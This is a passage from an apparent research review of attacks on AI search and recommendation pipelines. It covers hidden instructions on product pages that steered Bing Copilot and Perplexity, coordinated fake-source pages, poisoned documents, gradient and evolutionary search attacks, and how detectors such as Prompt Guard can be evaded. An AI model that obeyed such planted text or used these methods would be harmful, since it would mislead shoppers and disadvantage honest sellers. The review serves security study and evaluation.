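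A surrogate may also lack a whole stage of the pipeline. In a separate *SilentRetrieval* test, adding a reranker reduced how often the hostile documents reached the top ten, from 84.6 to 73.2 per cent.

### Searching without gradients

The remaining option is to try many versions of a text, keep the better ones and vary them again. *DeRAG* (Wang and Yu, 2025) used differential evolution to search for a string of up to five tokens that, when added to a user's question, would make the system retrieve a particular wrong document. The method maintains a population of candidate strings. In each round it combines three candidates into a new one, mixes that with a fourth, and replaces the fourth with the result if it scores at least as well.

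The choice of score matters more than the method of mixing. If a candidate scores 1 for getting the document into the top k and 0 otherwise, nearly all candidates tie at zero. Wang and Yu instead measured how far the document's similarity fell short of the k-th best document's. In the hotel example, raising the page from 0.71 to 0.73 would cut this shortfall from 0.03 to 0.01, so the score would improve before the answer changed. Limited to a few hundred model calls, their attack did about as well as a gradient-based one, and in some cases better. They call their method black-box because it needs no gradients, but it needs similarity scores, which a search assistant doesn't normally show users.

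In *GraphRAG-LTM*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared attacks with different levels of access on the same task. They studied document assistants that retrieve chunks of text and then follow links between the facts in them. The attacker changed words in a question, keeping its meaning similar, so that the assistant would no longer retrieve the chunks it needed. In one version, the attacker saw only the ranking of the results, tried synonyms one at a time, and kept those that moved the original chunks down the ranking.

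A stronger version had the retrieval model's gradients. To make use of them, Tang and colleagues replaced each chunk's rank with a smooth approximation:

rank of chunk i ≈ 1 + Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(sⱼ−sᵢ)/T))

The sum runs over the other candidate chunks j. A chunk with a much higher similarity than chunk i adds almost 1, and one with a much lower similarity adds almost nothing, so the total is close to the true rank but changes smoothly.

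With Llama 3 8B writing the answers, the average score for answer quality was 30.8 without an attack. It fell to 19.8 when the attacker saw only rankings and to 14.7 when the attacker had gradients, so the rankings-only attack did about two thirds as much damage. The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of gradients, because the attacker with gradients could also choose replacements from the retrieval model's whole vocabulary rather than only from a list of synonyms.

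A search without gradients needs the least information, but the work required grows quickly with the length of the text, and the search can get stuck on a version that no single change improves. When it stalls, the tester can't tell whether a better text exists.

### An image defence that looked up its neighbours

*Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) describes an image defence that researchers at Facebook built around retrieval. They reasoned that an altered image should still resemble ordinary photographs of the same thing. Their system found the 50 most similar images in a database of up to 50 billion, looked up the classifier's predictions for them and took a weighted average, without ever classifying the incoming image directly. As in a document assistant, the attacker's input determined which stored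 items affected the answer.

The researchers first tested attackers who had the classifier but didn't know about the defence. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the attack cut an undefended classifier's accuracy from 76.1 to 3.8 per cent. With the defence, which used a database of a billion images with relevant hashtags, accuracy was 68.1 per cent without an attack and 46.2 per cent under attack.

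Dubey and colleagues then designed two attacks that took the defence into account. In one, the attacker looked up the image's neighbours once, kept that list fixed, and added the neighbours' classification errors to the attack's objective. In the other, the attacker altered the image so that the features used for the search moved away from those of its neighbours. The defence gave only limited protection when the attacker had the defender's own database. It still worked when the attacker's database shared few images with the defender's, but accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap grew. The defence therefore depended largely on keeping the database secret, which the researchers thought practical because few attackers could collect the same hundreds of millions of images.

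Fixing the list of neighbours makes the calculation easier but ignores that an altered image has different neighbours. In the previous section's terms, the attacker optimises the response and leaves out the change in context. This flaw could make the defence look stronger than it is.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, attacked a related defence in which stored images vote on the label. A stored image has one vote if it is among the k nearest and none otherwise, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this sharp cutoff with a smooth curve, much like the one for the hotel page. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the designers' own adaptive attack had left accuracy at 88.9 per cent. The new attack reduced it to 17.4 per cent with the same limit on changes to the image.

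That attack still kept its cutoff and its selection of stored images fixed. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) recalculated both every 20 steps as the image changed and tried several starting points. They tested the new attack on their own small version of the Facebook defence, again on handwritten digits. The average change needed to fool it, measured as a distance between images, fell from 2.01 with the old attack to 1.26 with the new one. An undefended network needed a change of 1.40 under a standard attack, so the defence appeared to help only against the old attack. Sitawarin and Wagner didn't test the ImageNet system and say they can't conclude that it would fail.

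### A malware detector tested as a whole

Retests of this kind usually target one defence at a time, but Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) studied several working in sequence in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. They built OBELISK, a detector modelled on what antivirus companies have disclosed about their products. It first checks a program against 236 signatures (patterns found in known malware) and a list of known safe files. If nothing matches, a machine-learning model examines the file without running it. If that model can't settle the case, an emulator imitates a Windows computer and records what the program does, and a second model judges the record. Emulation takes about eight seconds per program, so the earlier stages save a lot of time.

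The researchers disguised 700 malicious programs by adding harmless content that didn't affect how they ran. They compared attackers with four levels of knowledge. The weakest had only a surrogate model. The others had the signatures, the file-examining model, or both.

Some of the harmless content came from ordinary software and happened to trigger signatures. An edit that made a program look safer to the machine-learning model could therefore get it caught one stage earlier, much as a more persuasive hotel page can drop out of the search results. In the standard version of OBELISK, signatures stopped about 75 per cent of attacks when the attacker didn't know them, and about 25 per cent when the attacker did and could avoid the telltale patterns.

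Ponte and colleagues argue that testing each part alone can understate the security of the whole system, because an early stage may weaken or block an attack before it reaches a later one. For the attacker who had an exact copy of the file-examining model but didn't know the signatures, a test of that model alone would have counted every program that fooled it as a success, including those the signatures would have caught. Isolated tests can also overstate security, since a real attacker can concentrate on the programs that get past every stage.

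The connections between stages created weaknesses too. Some versions of OBELISK let the file-examining model clear a program as safe without emulation. The version quickest to train caught about 96 per cent of ordinary malware with about 1 per cent false alarms, nearly as good as the best, but it did much worse under attack. An attacker could get through the entire detector by fooling the file-examining model, and the final stage stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. The slower standard version, which emulated every program the earlier stages hadn't identified, was the most resistant overall.

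All four attackers optimised their disguises against a surrogate or copies of the detector's early stages, with up to 500 queries per program, and then transferred them to the complete detector. At eight seconds per emulation, 500 queries to the complete detector could take more than an hour for one program and about a month for all 700 on a single emulator. Ponte and colleagues therefore treat the resistance they measured as an upper bound, because an attacker who optimised against the complete detector would do at least as well.

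## Product pages that steered Bing Copilot and Perplexity

Ponte and colleagues could test a whole malware detector because they had built it. Researchers testing a commercial search assistant see only its answers and can't choose which pages it retrieves. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) worked around the second limit by telling the assistants where to search.

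Adversarial search-engine optimisation means writing web content so that an AI search system finds it and favours it over competitors. The researchers concentrated on how content comes to be favoured. In what they call a preference manipulation attack, a seller adds text to a web page or a software tool's description that leads a model to choose the seller's product over others. They tested Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant, and Perplexity, which lets paying users choose between several language models. The results describe both products as of early 2024. After the researchers reported the attacks in March of that year, Microsoft acknowledged the problem and began to build further protections.

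The researchers put 50 dummy pages about invented cameras, books and news stories on their own domain. Some pages contained an injected instruction in tiny white text, which a visitor wouldn't notice but the model would read. A typical query named several of the products, told the assistant to look for them on that domain, and asked for a recommendation. Because the products didn't exist, training couldn't have biased the models for or against them. The researchers could also add or remove an attack without affecting anyone's real search results.

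### What the pages achieved

The simplest experiment used two comparable cameras. Without an attack, Bing Copilot always recommended both. When one camera's page carried a hidden instruction, Bing Copilot recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as its rival. That camera's recommendation rate couldn't rise above 100 per cent, so the advantage came entirely from the rival's rate falling to 40 per cent or less. Traditional search-engine optimisation, by contrast, offers no clear way to push a competitor's page down.

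The attack also worked against established brands. Bing Copilot recommended the invented cameras in 34.0 per cent of trials without the attack and 59.4 per cent with it, slightly above the 57.9 per cent for real cameras from companies such as Nikon and Fujifilm.

The hostile text could also be on a page other than the seller's own. In a test with news sites, one page contained an instruction to cite only a different site. This succeeded in at most 25 per cent of trials with Bing Copilot, compared with 95 to 100 per cent for direct attacks, and it worked best on the last page the model read. In 80 per cent of the successful cases, the answer didn't mention the page that contained the instruction.

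The researchers also tested plugins, third-party tools that a model chooses between by reading their descriptions. They gave Claude 3 and GPT-4 several plugins that claimed to fetch news or flight times. The models were up to 7.2 times as likely to choose a plugin with a manipulated description as a comparable competitor. In some cases, the manipulation raised a plugin's selection rate from zero to over 90 per cent.

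### Persuasion without instructions

An attacker who injects an instruction is trying to replace the user's request with their own, while one who uses persuasion leaves the request unchanged. For example, when a user asks for the best camera, a product page gives reasons to think that one camera is the best, and the model answers the request using bad evidence.

In the 2024 tests, explicit instructions worked best on search assistants, but greeting the assistant by name and praising the product was sometimes enough. Claims that echoed the user's wording were especially effective. In one comparison, the attacker's camera was the only product in the answer 36 per cent of the time when the claim matched the user's wording, and 0 to 9 per cent of the time when it didn't. With plugins, calling one the best source of news had no effect, but accusing rival developers of serious crimes did. The printed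 example of such an accusation also tells the model which plugin to use, so it isn't pure persuasion. Simple praise may work better elsewhere. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) describes an attack on tool selection that achieved high success rates with descriptions such as "best tool".

Developers can train a model to ignore commands in retrieved text, or mark the user's words so that the model can distinguish them from that text. Neither measure works against a false product claim, because it contains no command. A shopping assistant is supposed to use information from product pages, so it would have to check the claims to reject the false ones. It is also unclear what counts as an attack, since ordinary search optimisation encourages sellers to match their customers' wording.

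In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 13 newer models. They saved real search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, then replaced up to three of each question's ten results with pages promoting a particular brand. The table gives the share of test cases in which the answer recommended that brand.

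| What the attacker supplies | Average of 13 models | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False claims hidden in the same places | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False claims only in the search-result summary | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page that imitates an official institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
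| An official-looking page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden instructions had almost stopped working, with a success rate of 0.3 per cent, while coordinated false evidence succeeded in more than a third of cases. Chen and colleagues used the same pages against every model, so an attacker who optimised the instructions for one model might exceed 0.3 per cent.

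The number of apparently separate sources mattered more than repetition. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, one page from the set of agreeing sources succeeded in 39 per cent of cases, two in 55 per cent and three in 77 per cent. Extra copies of a single official-looking page made little difference, so a seller can gain more from three cheap websites than from one elaborate one.

The success rate across all attacks ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding a prompt that warned about doubtful sources and injected commands cut the attack success rates for three of the more vulnerable models by about 7 to 11 percentage points, but none fell below 6 per cent. Models can also be too suspicious. In a side test about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases with no attack.

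### When every seller attacks

If an attack helps one seller, others will use it too. Nestaas and colleagues had four invented products compete and varied how many of their pages carried an attack. A seller did better by attacking, no matter how many rivals already were. Yet when all four attacked, the assistants recommended each product less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages carried attacks. When the same model chose among news plugins, it normally picked a neutral service. If only one broadcaster attacked, the model switched to that broadcaster, but if several did, it went back to the neutral service or chose nothing.

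This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if none had. As an invented example, suppose two hotels each get 50 bookings a month through an assistant. If only one manipulates its page, it gets 70 and the other gets 20. If both do, some travellers stop trusting the assistant, and each hotel gets 35. Each hotel gets more bookings by manipulating its page whatever the other does (70 instead of 50, or 35 instead of 20), but when both do it, each gets 15 fewer than if neither had.

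Sellers meet again every month, which can make restraint worthwhile. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models the contest as an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each hotel holds back until the other attacks, and then attacks for ever. A hotel that breaks the peace gains 20 bookings at once and loses 15 in every later month. If it values each month's bookings at δ times those of the month before, restraint pays when

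15δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 20

which means that δ must be at least 0.57. A hotel that expects to close next year may have a lower δ than one that plans to stay for decades.

Hu finds that making attacks less successful can, under certain conditions, encourage them. In the hotel example, suppose a new filter blocks some attacks, so that a lone attacker gets 66 bookings, its rival gets 28, and two attackers get 45 each. Attacking while the rival holds back now gains only 16 bookings, but the later loss falls to 5 a month, so hotels hold back only if their δ is at least 0.76. A hotel with a δ of 0.7 would have held back before the filter and would attack after it. The model also assumes that sellers can see each other's attacks. Hidden text makes attacks difficult to see, so restraint is harder to sustain.

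A test with one attacker measures that seller's advantage over honest competitors, which may disappear once they copy the method. It also can't show whether the assistant stops making recommendations when it meets several attacks. Even in a test with several attackers, individual success rates can mislead. If four sellers attack and the assistant recommends each in a quarter of its answers, no single attack looks effective, although the attacks may have shaped every answer. In P(c|x), the context c includes the competitors' pages, so the effect of one seller's text depends on what the others have written.

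Honest rewriting also brought smaller average gains as more sellers adopted it in *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), which tested changes such as adding statistics or a more authoritative tone on more than 1,900 queries. Most of the changes did little even for a single seller. Moving a document higher in the list that the model reads helped much more. But position made no significant difference for the coordinated false pages that Chen and colleagues tested on Gemini 3 Flash.

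### The page already had to rank highly

Nestaas and colleagues say that a seller would also need ordinary search-engine optimisation to reach the top results, which they leave out of scope. Their dummy pages ranked too low to appear for a request such as "recommend a camera", so in the main experiments they directed the assistant to their own domain.

As in the earlier hotel examples, a page's success rate is the chance that it is retrieved, r, times the chance that the model recommends it after reading it, q. The experiments measured q in a setting designed to bring r close to 1. If the page that scored 59.4 per cent reached the context for only one in 100 ordinary requests, it would be recommended in about 0.6 per cent of them. The hidden instruction raised q by 25 points, but the experiments don't show whether it would raise or lower r. In this respect they are close to a frozen-context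 test, even though they ran on live products with real search indexes.

In one of two additional experiments, the researchers added an injection to a footnote on their laboratory's GitHub page and asked general questions about the laboratory without naming a domain. In all 23 trials where one of three models on Perplexity read the page, the answer repeated the planted claim that GitHub was the most reliable source. All five attacks on Bing Copilot also worked. An injection can therefore succeed in an ordinary search, but this page already ranked near the top for the laboratory's name and faced far less competition than a camera's product page would.

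The other experiment recorded which pages Bing Copilot read when asked about popular topics of 2023. In half of the searches, at least one of those pages ranked below tenth in Bing's index, so it wouldn't have appeared on the first page of ordinary results. A seller's page may therefore not need to rank in the top ten for Copilot to read it, though none of the pages in this experiment was designed to get Copilot to read it.

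The retrieval step can also change without notice. On 11 April 2024, Bing Copilot began treating the dummy pages as a different type of search result, and the original code stopped giving the same results. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) notes that other studies of content optimisation also assume that the page stays in the context, without testing whether it survives retrieval and reranking.

### Manipulated recommendations in deployed assistants

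Some later tests did send planted content through an entire live system. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then repeated his invented claim to be one of them. Hardly anyone searches for that subject, so the page had almost no competition.

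*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) covers a study in which researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but posts on other topics mostly failed. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 Chinese television broadcast on consumer rights, in which a paid service got leading assistants to rank an invented product first in its category after only a few days. Because the products and claims were invented, the planted content almost certainly caused these answers.

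Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues paid a marketing firm to publish two articles about a company they had invented, then searched for accounts that behaved like the ones that published them. They found 3,755 on three Chinese platforms, analysed the articles of 1,985, and counted 466,357 apparent paid promotions, mostly for ordinary goods and services. On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the typical account had nine followers, so the articles depended on search engines and assistants to reach readers.

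Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants buyers' questions in October 2026. Of the cited pages the researchers could retrieve, between 4.5 and 20 per cent came from the network, depending on how strictly they attributed a page to it. The higher figure includes genuine coverage of the network's clients. In a larger test with eight assistants, 52 per cent of answers named the client and 68 per cent named a leading competitor.

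These figures show exposure, but not that the articles caused the recommendations. Some clients were already known, and the number of articles about a client had no clear relation to how often assistants named it. The researchers also got the ChatGPT results from older models through a developer interface.

After the broadcast, China's internet regulator began a campaign against the misuse of AI and named this kind of malicious marketing as a form of data poisoning. On the network's main Bilibili accounts, titles that promised a ranking fell from 50 per cent of promotions in December 2025 to 18 per cent in September 2026, while titles phrased as buyers' questions became more common. A filter trained on the old titles would have missed many of the new ones, though the timing doesn't prove that the sellers were trying to avoid detection.

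Some site owners use injected instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two catalogues of internet-connected servers and confirmed about 15,400 injections, of which roughly 1,500 tried to manipulate someone's reputation. In controlled trials, models complied at most 8 per cent of the time, and about 1 per cent or less when they received the page with its structure intact. Microsoft (2026) found 50 promotional prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. The prompts were behind links, often "summarise" buttons, and instructed an assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time.

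The evidence on political content is mixed. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about close races for the House of Representatives. In about half of the answers, ChatGPT cited sites that looked like local news but promoted Democratic candidates. NPR couldn't identify who ran the sites. An earlier NPR test, reported in Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026), used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The results of the two tests may differ because journalists had already examined the foreign stories, while few other sites cover a single local candidate in detail.

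A shopping test by the company Podqi comes closest to measuring harm. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57 per cent recommended it as a place to shop. But Podqi counted answers rather than purchases, and the figures don't show whether the sites' owners had written them to attract AI systems. To measure the harm from manipulation, researchers would have to compare what people buy and how much money they lose with and without the hostile pages in the search results.

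## Seven recommendation attacks retested through retrieval and reranking

The experiments on Bing Copilot and Perplexity did not show how an attack affects a page's chances in an ordinary search. In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (May 2026), Yin, Wang and colleagues retested seven published attacks on product recommendation in a pipeline where the hostile page first had to get through retrieval and reranking. They concluded that earlier tests had substantially overstated the danger.

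Researchers had tested whole pipelines before. *Rag 'n Roll* (2024), for example, ran indirect prompt injections against several complete RAG set-ups. But most studies of attacks on product recommendation had skipped retrieval and reranking.

### The seven attacks

Each attack adds text to a product's description. The attacks differ in how the attacker finds that text and how much access this takes.

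The fixed-instruction attack adds the same text to every product, so it needs no access. The text contains an arbitrary marker and an instruction to treat that marker as the main sign of relevance. The attack comes from *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025), which studied language models that rank documents by comparing them. Stronger models were more susceptible, perhaps because they follow instructions better.

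Three attacks use a language model to write the text and revise it based on the target's output. Two of them, CORE-reason and CORE-review, come from *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). A writer model drafts an argument for the product, the attacker adds it to the description, and the target model ranks the whole list. If the ranking is too far from the one the attacker wants, the writer model revises the draft. CORE-reason's text resembles a shopping guide, and CORE-review's resembles a customer's account of trying the alternatives. In the paper's test, 20 people asked to spot manipulated text suspected 18 per cent of the CORE-review samples and 12 per cent of the unaltered ones. The third attack, TAP, develops several candidate texts at once and keeps those that move the product furthest up the list.

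The other three attacks, STS, SRP and RAF, need full access to the model. They use its gradients to find about 30 tokens that make the model more likely to name the product first. SRP and RAF also try to keep the text readable.

### Two protocols and three measures

Yin and colleagues used a public Amazon collection of shopping queries in which people had labelled products as exact matches, substitutes, complements or irrelevant. They kept queries with at least 40 labelled products and drew 200 for each of two retrievers. BM25 scores products by the words they share with the query, and the other, a dense retriever, compares vectors.

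The retriever passes ten products to a reranker, which reads them together and writes out a new order. The top five go to the generator, which writes the answer and recommends three. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, is both the reranker and the generator. The researchers chose it partly because their earlier study, *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had found it good at reranking and easy to attack.

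For each query, the researchers attacked the product the reranker had ranked tenth and, in separate runs, the one ranked sixth. The generator receives only the top five products, so it couldn't have recommended either one before the attack, and every success must therefore come from the added text.

In the end-to-end test, the researchers changed the product in the collection, rebuilt the search index and reran the whole pipeline. In the frozen-context test, they put the changed product into a fixed list of ten and skipped the new search. Both tests included the reranker, unlike most earlier frozen-context tests, so comparing them shows the effect of retrieval. They measured the reranker's effect separately.

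They recorded three measures, each as a share of the 200 queries:

- **Retrieved:** the product is among the ten that the retriever passes to the reranker.
- **Reached the generator:** the product is among the top five after reranking.
- **Recommended:** the product's title appears in the generator's answer.

A product must be retrieved before it can reach the generator, and must reach the generator before it can be recommended. Dividing each measure by the previous one therefore gives the success rate at a single stage.

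### Where each attack failed

The table shows BM25 results for products that started in tenth place. The last column is the recommended share divided by the share that reached the generator.

| Attack | Recommended, frozen test | Retrieved, end to end | Reached generator, end to end | Recommended, end to end | Recommended once it reached the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 41.0% | 50.5% | 15.5% | 12.0% | 77% |
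| CORE-review | 51.5% | 89.5% | 61.0% | 46.5% | 76% |
| CORE-reason | 44.5% | 91.0% | 62.5% | 48.0% | 77% |
| TAP | 57.0% | 89.5% | 40.5% | 39.5% | 98% |
| SRP | 2.0% | 74.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2 of 6 cases |
| RAF | 1.5% | 78.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 5 of 8 cases |
| STS | 2.0% | 66.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1 of 2 cases |

The fixed instruction succeeded for only 24 of the 200 queries. Retrieval dropped 99 of the altered products because the instruction diluted the words and meaning that had matched the query. The reranker removed another 70. The generator recommended 24 of the 31 that reached it, or 77 per cent, so it accounts for only 7 of the 176 failures. Someone who saw only the overall success rate of 12 per cent might wrongly conclude that the generator usually resists the attack.

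The 77 per cent doesn't prove that the instruction swayed the generator, either. The generator picks three products out of five, so random choice would include the attacker's product 60 per cent of the time, and 31 cases are too few to tell these rates apart with much confidence. In a better test, Yin and colleagues gave the generator lists of ten products without reranking, with the attacker's product last. The generator recommended it in 11 per cent of cases with the fixed instruction and 77.5 per cent with TAP. The fixed instruction thus seems to work mainly on the reranker, the kind of model its designers had in mind, while TAP's text is very effective on the generator.

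In the full pipeline, TAP failed mainly at reranking. Retrieval kept 179 of its 200 products, the reranker removed 98 of those, and the generator recommended 79 of the remaining 81. A tester who wanted to improve TAP would work on the reranking stage, whereas the fixed instruction first needs to get through retrieval.

Rerankers can help attackers. When the researchers added one to a fixed list, the share of products recommended rose by an average of 16.5 percentage points across the seven attacks. Passing on only the top five instead of all ten reduced that gain by 4.6 points. Earlier frozen-context tests that left out the reranker may therefore have understated some attacks.

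The reranker was also more likely to promote an attacked product that came late in its input, while the generator favoured one that came early. For the fixed instruction, moving the same product from sixth to tenth place in the reranker's input raised its chance of reaching the top three from 31 to 66 per cent. The frozen test always put these products in tenth place, which may partly explain why the reranker let through 65 per cent of them there, but only 31 per cent of those that survived retrieval in the end-to-end test.

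### An attack that retrieval made stronger

CORE-reason did better end to end than in the frozen test. For products that started tenth, its success rate rose from 44.5 to 48 per cent with BM25 and from 54.5 to 59 per cent with the dense retriever. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the gains were larger for products that started sixth, from 57 to 63.5 per cent with BM25 and from 55 to 75.5 per cent with the dense retriever.

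Yin and colleagues trace the gain to the examples that CORE-reason gives its writer model, which lead the model to repeat the user's query several times. The dense retriever kept 99.5 per cent of the products that had started sixth and often moved them up the list. In the frozen test, a better match with the query couldn't improve the product's starting position.

An attack can therefore be more successful in the real system than in a frozen-context test. The change in context hurt the attacker in the invented hotel examples but helped with CORE-reason. A red team that ran only frozen tests would have overestimated the fixed instruction and underestimated CORE-reason. With BM25, it would also have ranked TAP above both CORE attacks, although TAP did worse than either in the real system.

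Some of CORE-reason's success may have little to do with deception, since an honest description that repeated the query might also rise in the search results. *SafeGEO* (2026) controls for this by comparing each of its 22 attack variants with a truthful rewrite in the same format. A similar comparison in the full pipeline would show how much of the gain comes from the misleading content. Honest rewriting can also lower a page's ranking. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, describes a full-pipeline test by Kim and colleagues in which rewrites aimed at the later stages made pages do worse in retrieval and reranking.

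### Did earlier tests overstate the threat?

Yin and colleagues argue that frozen-context tests skip the two stages where attacks are most likely to fail. For products that started tenth, the average success rate over all attacks and both retrievers fell from 30 per cent in the frozen test to 23 per cent end to end. The frozen test badly overstated the success of two attacks, with the fixed instruction falling from about 44 to 15 per cent and TAP from 57 to 40 per cent.

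For products that started sixth, however, the average was 33 per cent in both tests. The fixed instruction still did worse in the retest, but TAP did about equally well in each, and both CORE attacks did better. So the overstatement depends on the attack and on where the product starts. A product just below the cutoff can match the query less well and still succeed, as long as it stays in the top ten and the reranker then promotes it.

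Retrieval also explains little of the gap between these results and the most alarming published ones. Jin and colleagues reported that the better version of CORE put a product in the top three in 86.6 per cent of trials, averaged over four commercial models. In the retest, the two CORE attacks averaged 52 per cent in the frozen test and 50 per cent end to end, for products that started tenth, so nearly all of the drop appeared before retrieval was involved. The retest also used different products and models. Jin and colleagues had each commercial model write the text used against it, whereas the retest used Qwen3-8B, which is probably a weaker writer.

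The gradient attacks barely worked on the generator even without retrieval or reranking. They scored 2.5 per cent or less in the frozen test, where retrieval couldn't remove any products. When the generator received the products directly, in tenth place and with no reranker, it recommended them in only 1 to 2 per cent of cases. This casts doubt on Yin and colleagues' explanation that the attacks collapse end to end because retrieval removes about a quarter of the products and the reranker demotes others.

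Other researchers got very different results. In a frozen-context comparison, Jin and colleagues found that the same three methods put products in the top three in 42 to 64 per cent of trials, even though they optimised the text on a different model from the ones they tested. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) reported weaker results for the older methods in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, the paper that introduced RAF. They shuffled the lists of products so that the target no longer always came last. Without an attack, its average rank should be 5.5. With STS, it was between 5.6 and 6.9 across four models and three types of product, so STS did not appear to help. SRP had mixed results, while RAF achieved average ranks between 2.4 and 5.3.

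STS may therefore be a weak attack whose earlier success depended on a particular test. RAF's failure is harder to explain, because it had worked on models of similar size. RAF may depend on the exact wording of the prompt or on the model, or the new version may have been worse than the original. Running each attack in its original setting first would help distinguish these explanations. If RAF worked there and failed on the Amazon products, researchers could change the prompt, the model and the product list one at a time.

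### A detector that had seen every attack

Yin and colleagues also argue that the threat is narrower than it seemed because the attacks are easy to detect. Results from existing detectors didn't support this. Meta's Prompt Guard detected the fixed instruction well but missed almost every product altered by TAP or CORE. After the researchers trained Prompt Guard further on examples from 104 queries, its F1 score averaged 96.9 per cent on a test set with equal numbers of attacked and clean products. A high F1 score means that a detector catches most attacks and that most of its alarms are correct.

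The training and test sets used different queries, so the detector couldn't memorise particular products, but both sets contained all seven attacks. The fixed instruction is identical every time, and the CORE texts follow the style of a single example. The test shows that the detector can recognise more text of the kinds it was trained on, but an attacker who changed the template might get past it.

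A stricter test would leave whole kinds of attack out of the training data, as *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) does. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which ordinary splits between training and test data inflated a common measure of detector quality by several points, compared with tests on a dataset left out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that a detector for attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions did well on the stricter test. Its developers left each of four families of attack out of training in turn, and it caught an average of 99.98 per cent of the attacks in the missing family, with no false alarms. However, none of the attackers had designed their text to evade that detector.

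The retrained Prompt Guard also raised false alarms. When about one product in ten carried an attack, 29 per cent of the products it flagged were clean, which implies that it flagged roughly 4 per cent of all clean products. If only one product in a thousand carried an attack, about 98 per cent of its alarms would be false, and honest sellers would suffer most of the harm.

### What the pipeline left out

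Yin and colleagues call their pipeline minimal and realistic. It has no query rewriting, personalised search, memory, tools or checks on the final answer, and any of these could make an attack stronger or weaker. The retriever and the models saw only product titles and descriptions. Real shopping systems may also use ratings, sales and brand reputation, which are harder to fake, so the measured rates may be too high for those systems. The experiments covered only shopping, and the results might differ in medicine or finance.

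The researchers also used only one language model. Comparing several is difficult because each would rank the products differently before the attack. The product in tenth place for one model might be fourth for another, so the attacks would not have the same targets.

All the targets had also ranked in the top ten before the attack, so the results don't show what would happen to a page that started in 300th place. Retrieval would probably block most attacks from pages ranked that low, but a text that repeats the query, as CORE-reason's does, might lift some of them into the top ten.

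None of the seven attacks was optimised against the full pipeline. The gradient attacks tried to make a model name the product first, and CORE and TAP used feedback on rankings or recommendations, so an attacker couldn't tell when a change of wording hurt retrieval. CORE-reason matched the queries well as a side effect of its examples. The end-to-end rates therefore come from attacks built for an easier setting, and a seller who knew about the search stage could try to adapt the attack to it.

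Suppose a new version of the fixed instruction survived BM25 retrieval in 91 per cent of cases, as CORE-reason did. By a rough calculation, its success rate would rise from 12 to about 22 per cent if the later stages affected it as they did in the end-to-end test, or to about 37 per cent if they affected it as they did in the frozen test. The real figure could be lower, because text added to improve retrieval might weaken the instruction.

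Yin and colleagues recommend that an attack keep the query's words and meaning, work at every stage and succeed from different positions in the list. They didn't build an attack to meet all three requirements, but researchers working on poisoned documents have redesigned failed attacks for the full pipeline.

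## Poisoned documents that failed after chunking, then worked once redesigned

In a poisoning attack, someone adds false documents to the collection that a retrieval-augmented system searches, so that the system gives a particular wrong answer to a particular question. The attacker might edit a wiki page, publish a website or upload a file to a company's internal library. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the attacker altered the description of an existing product.

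### The two parts of a poisoned document

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions that a poisoned document must meet. The system must retrieve it for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. These conditions can conflict, because a document that merely repeats the question matches it perfectly but doesn't suggest any answer.

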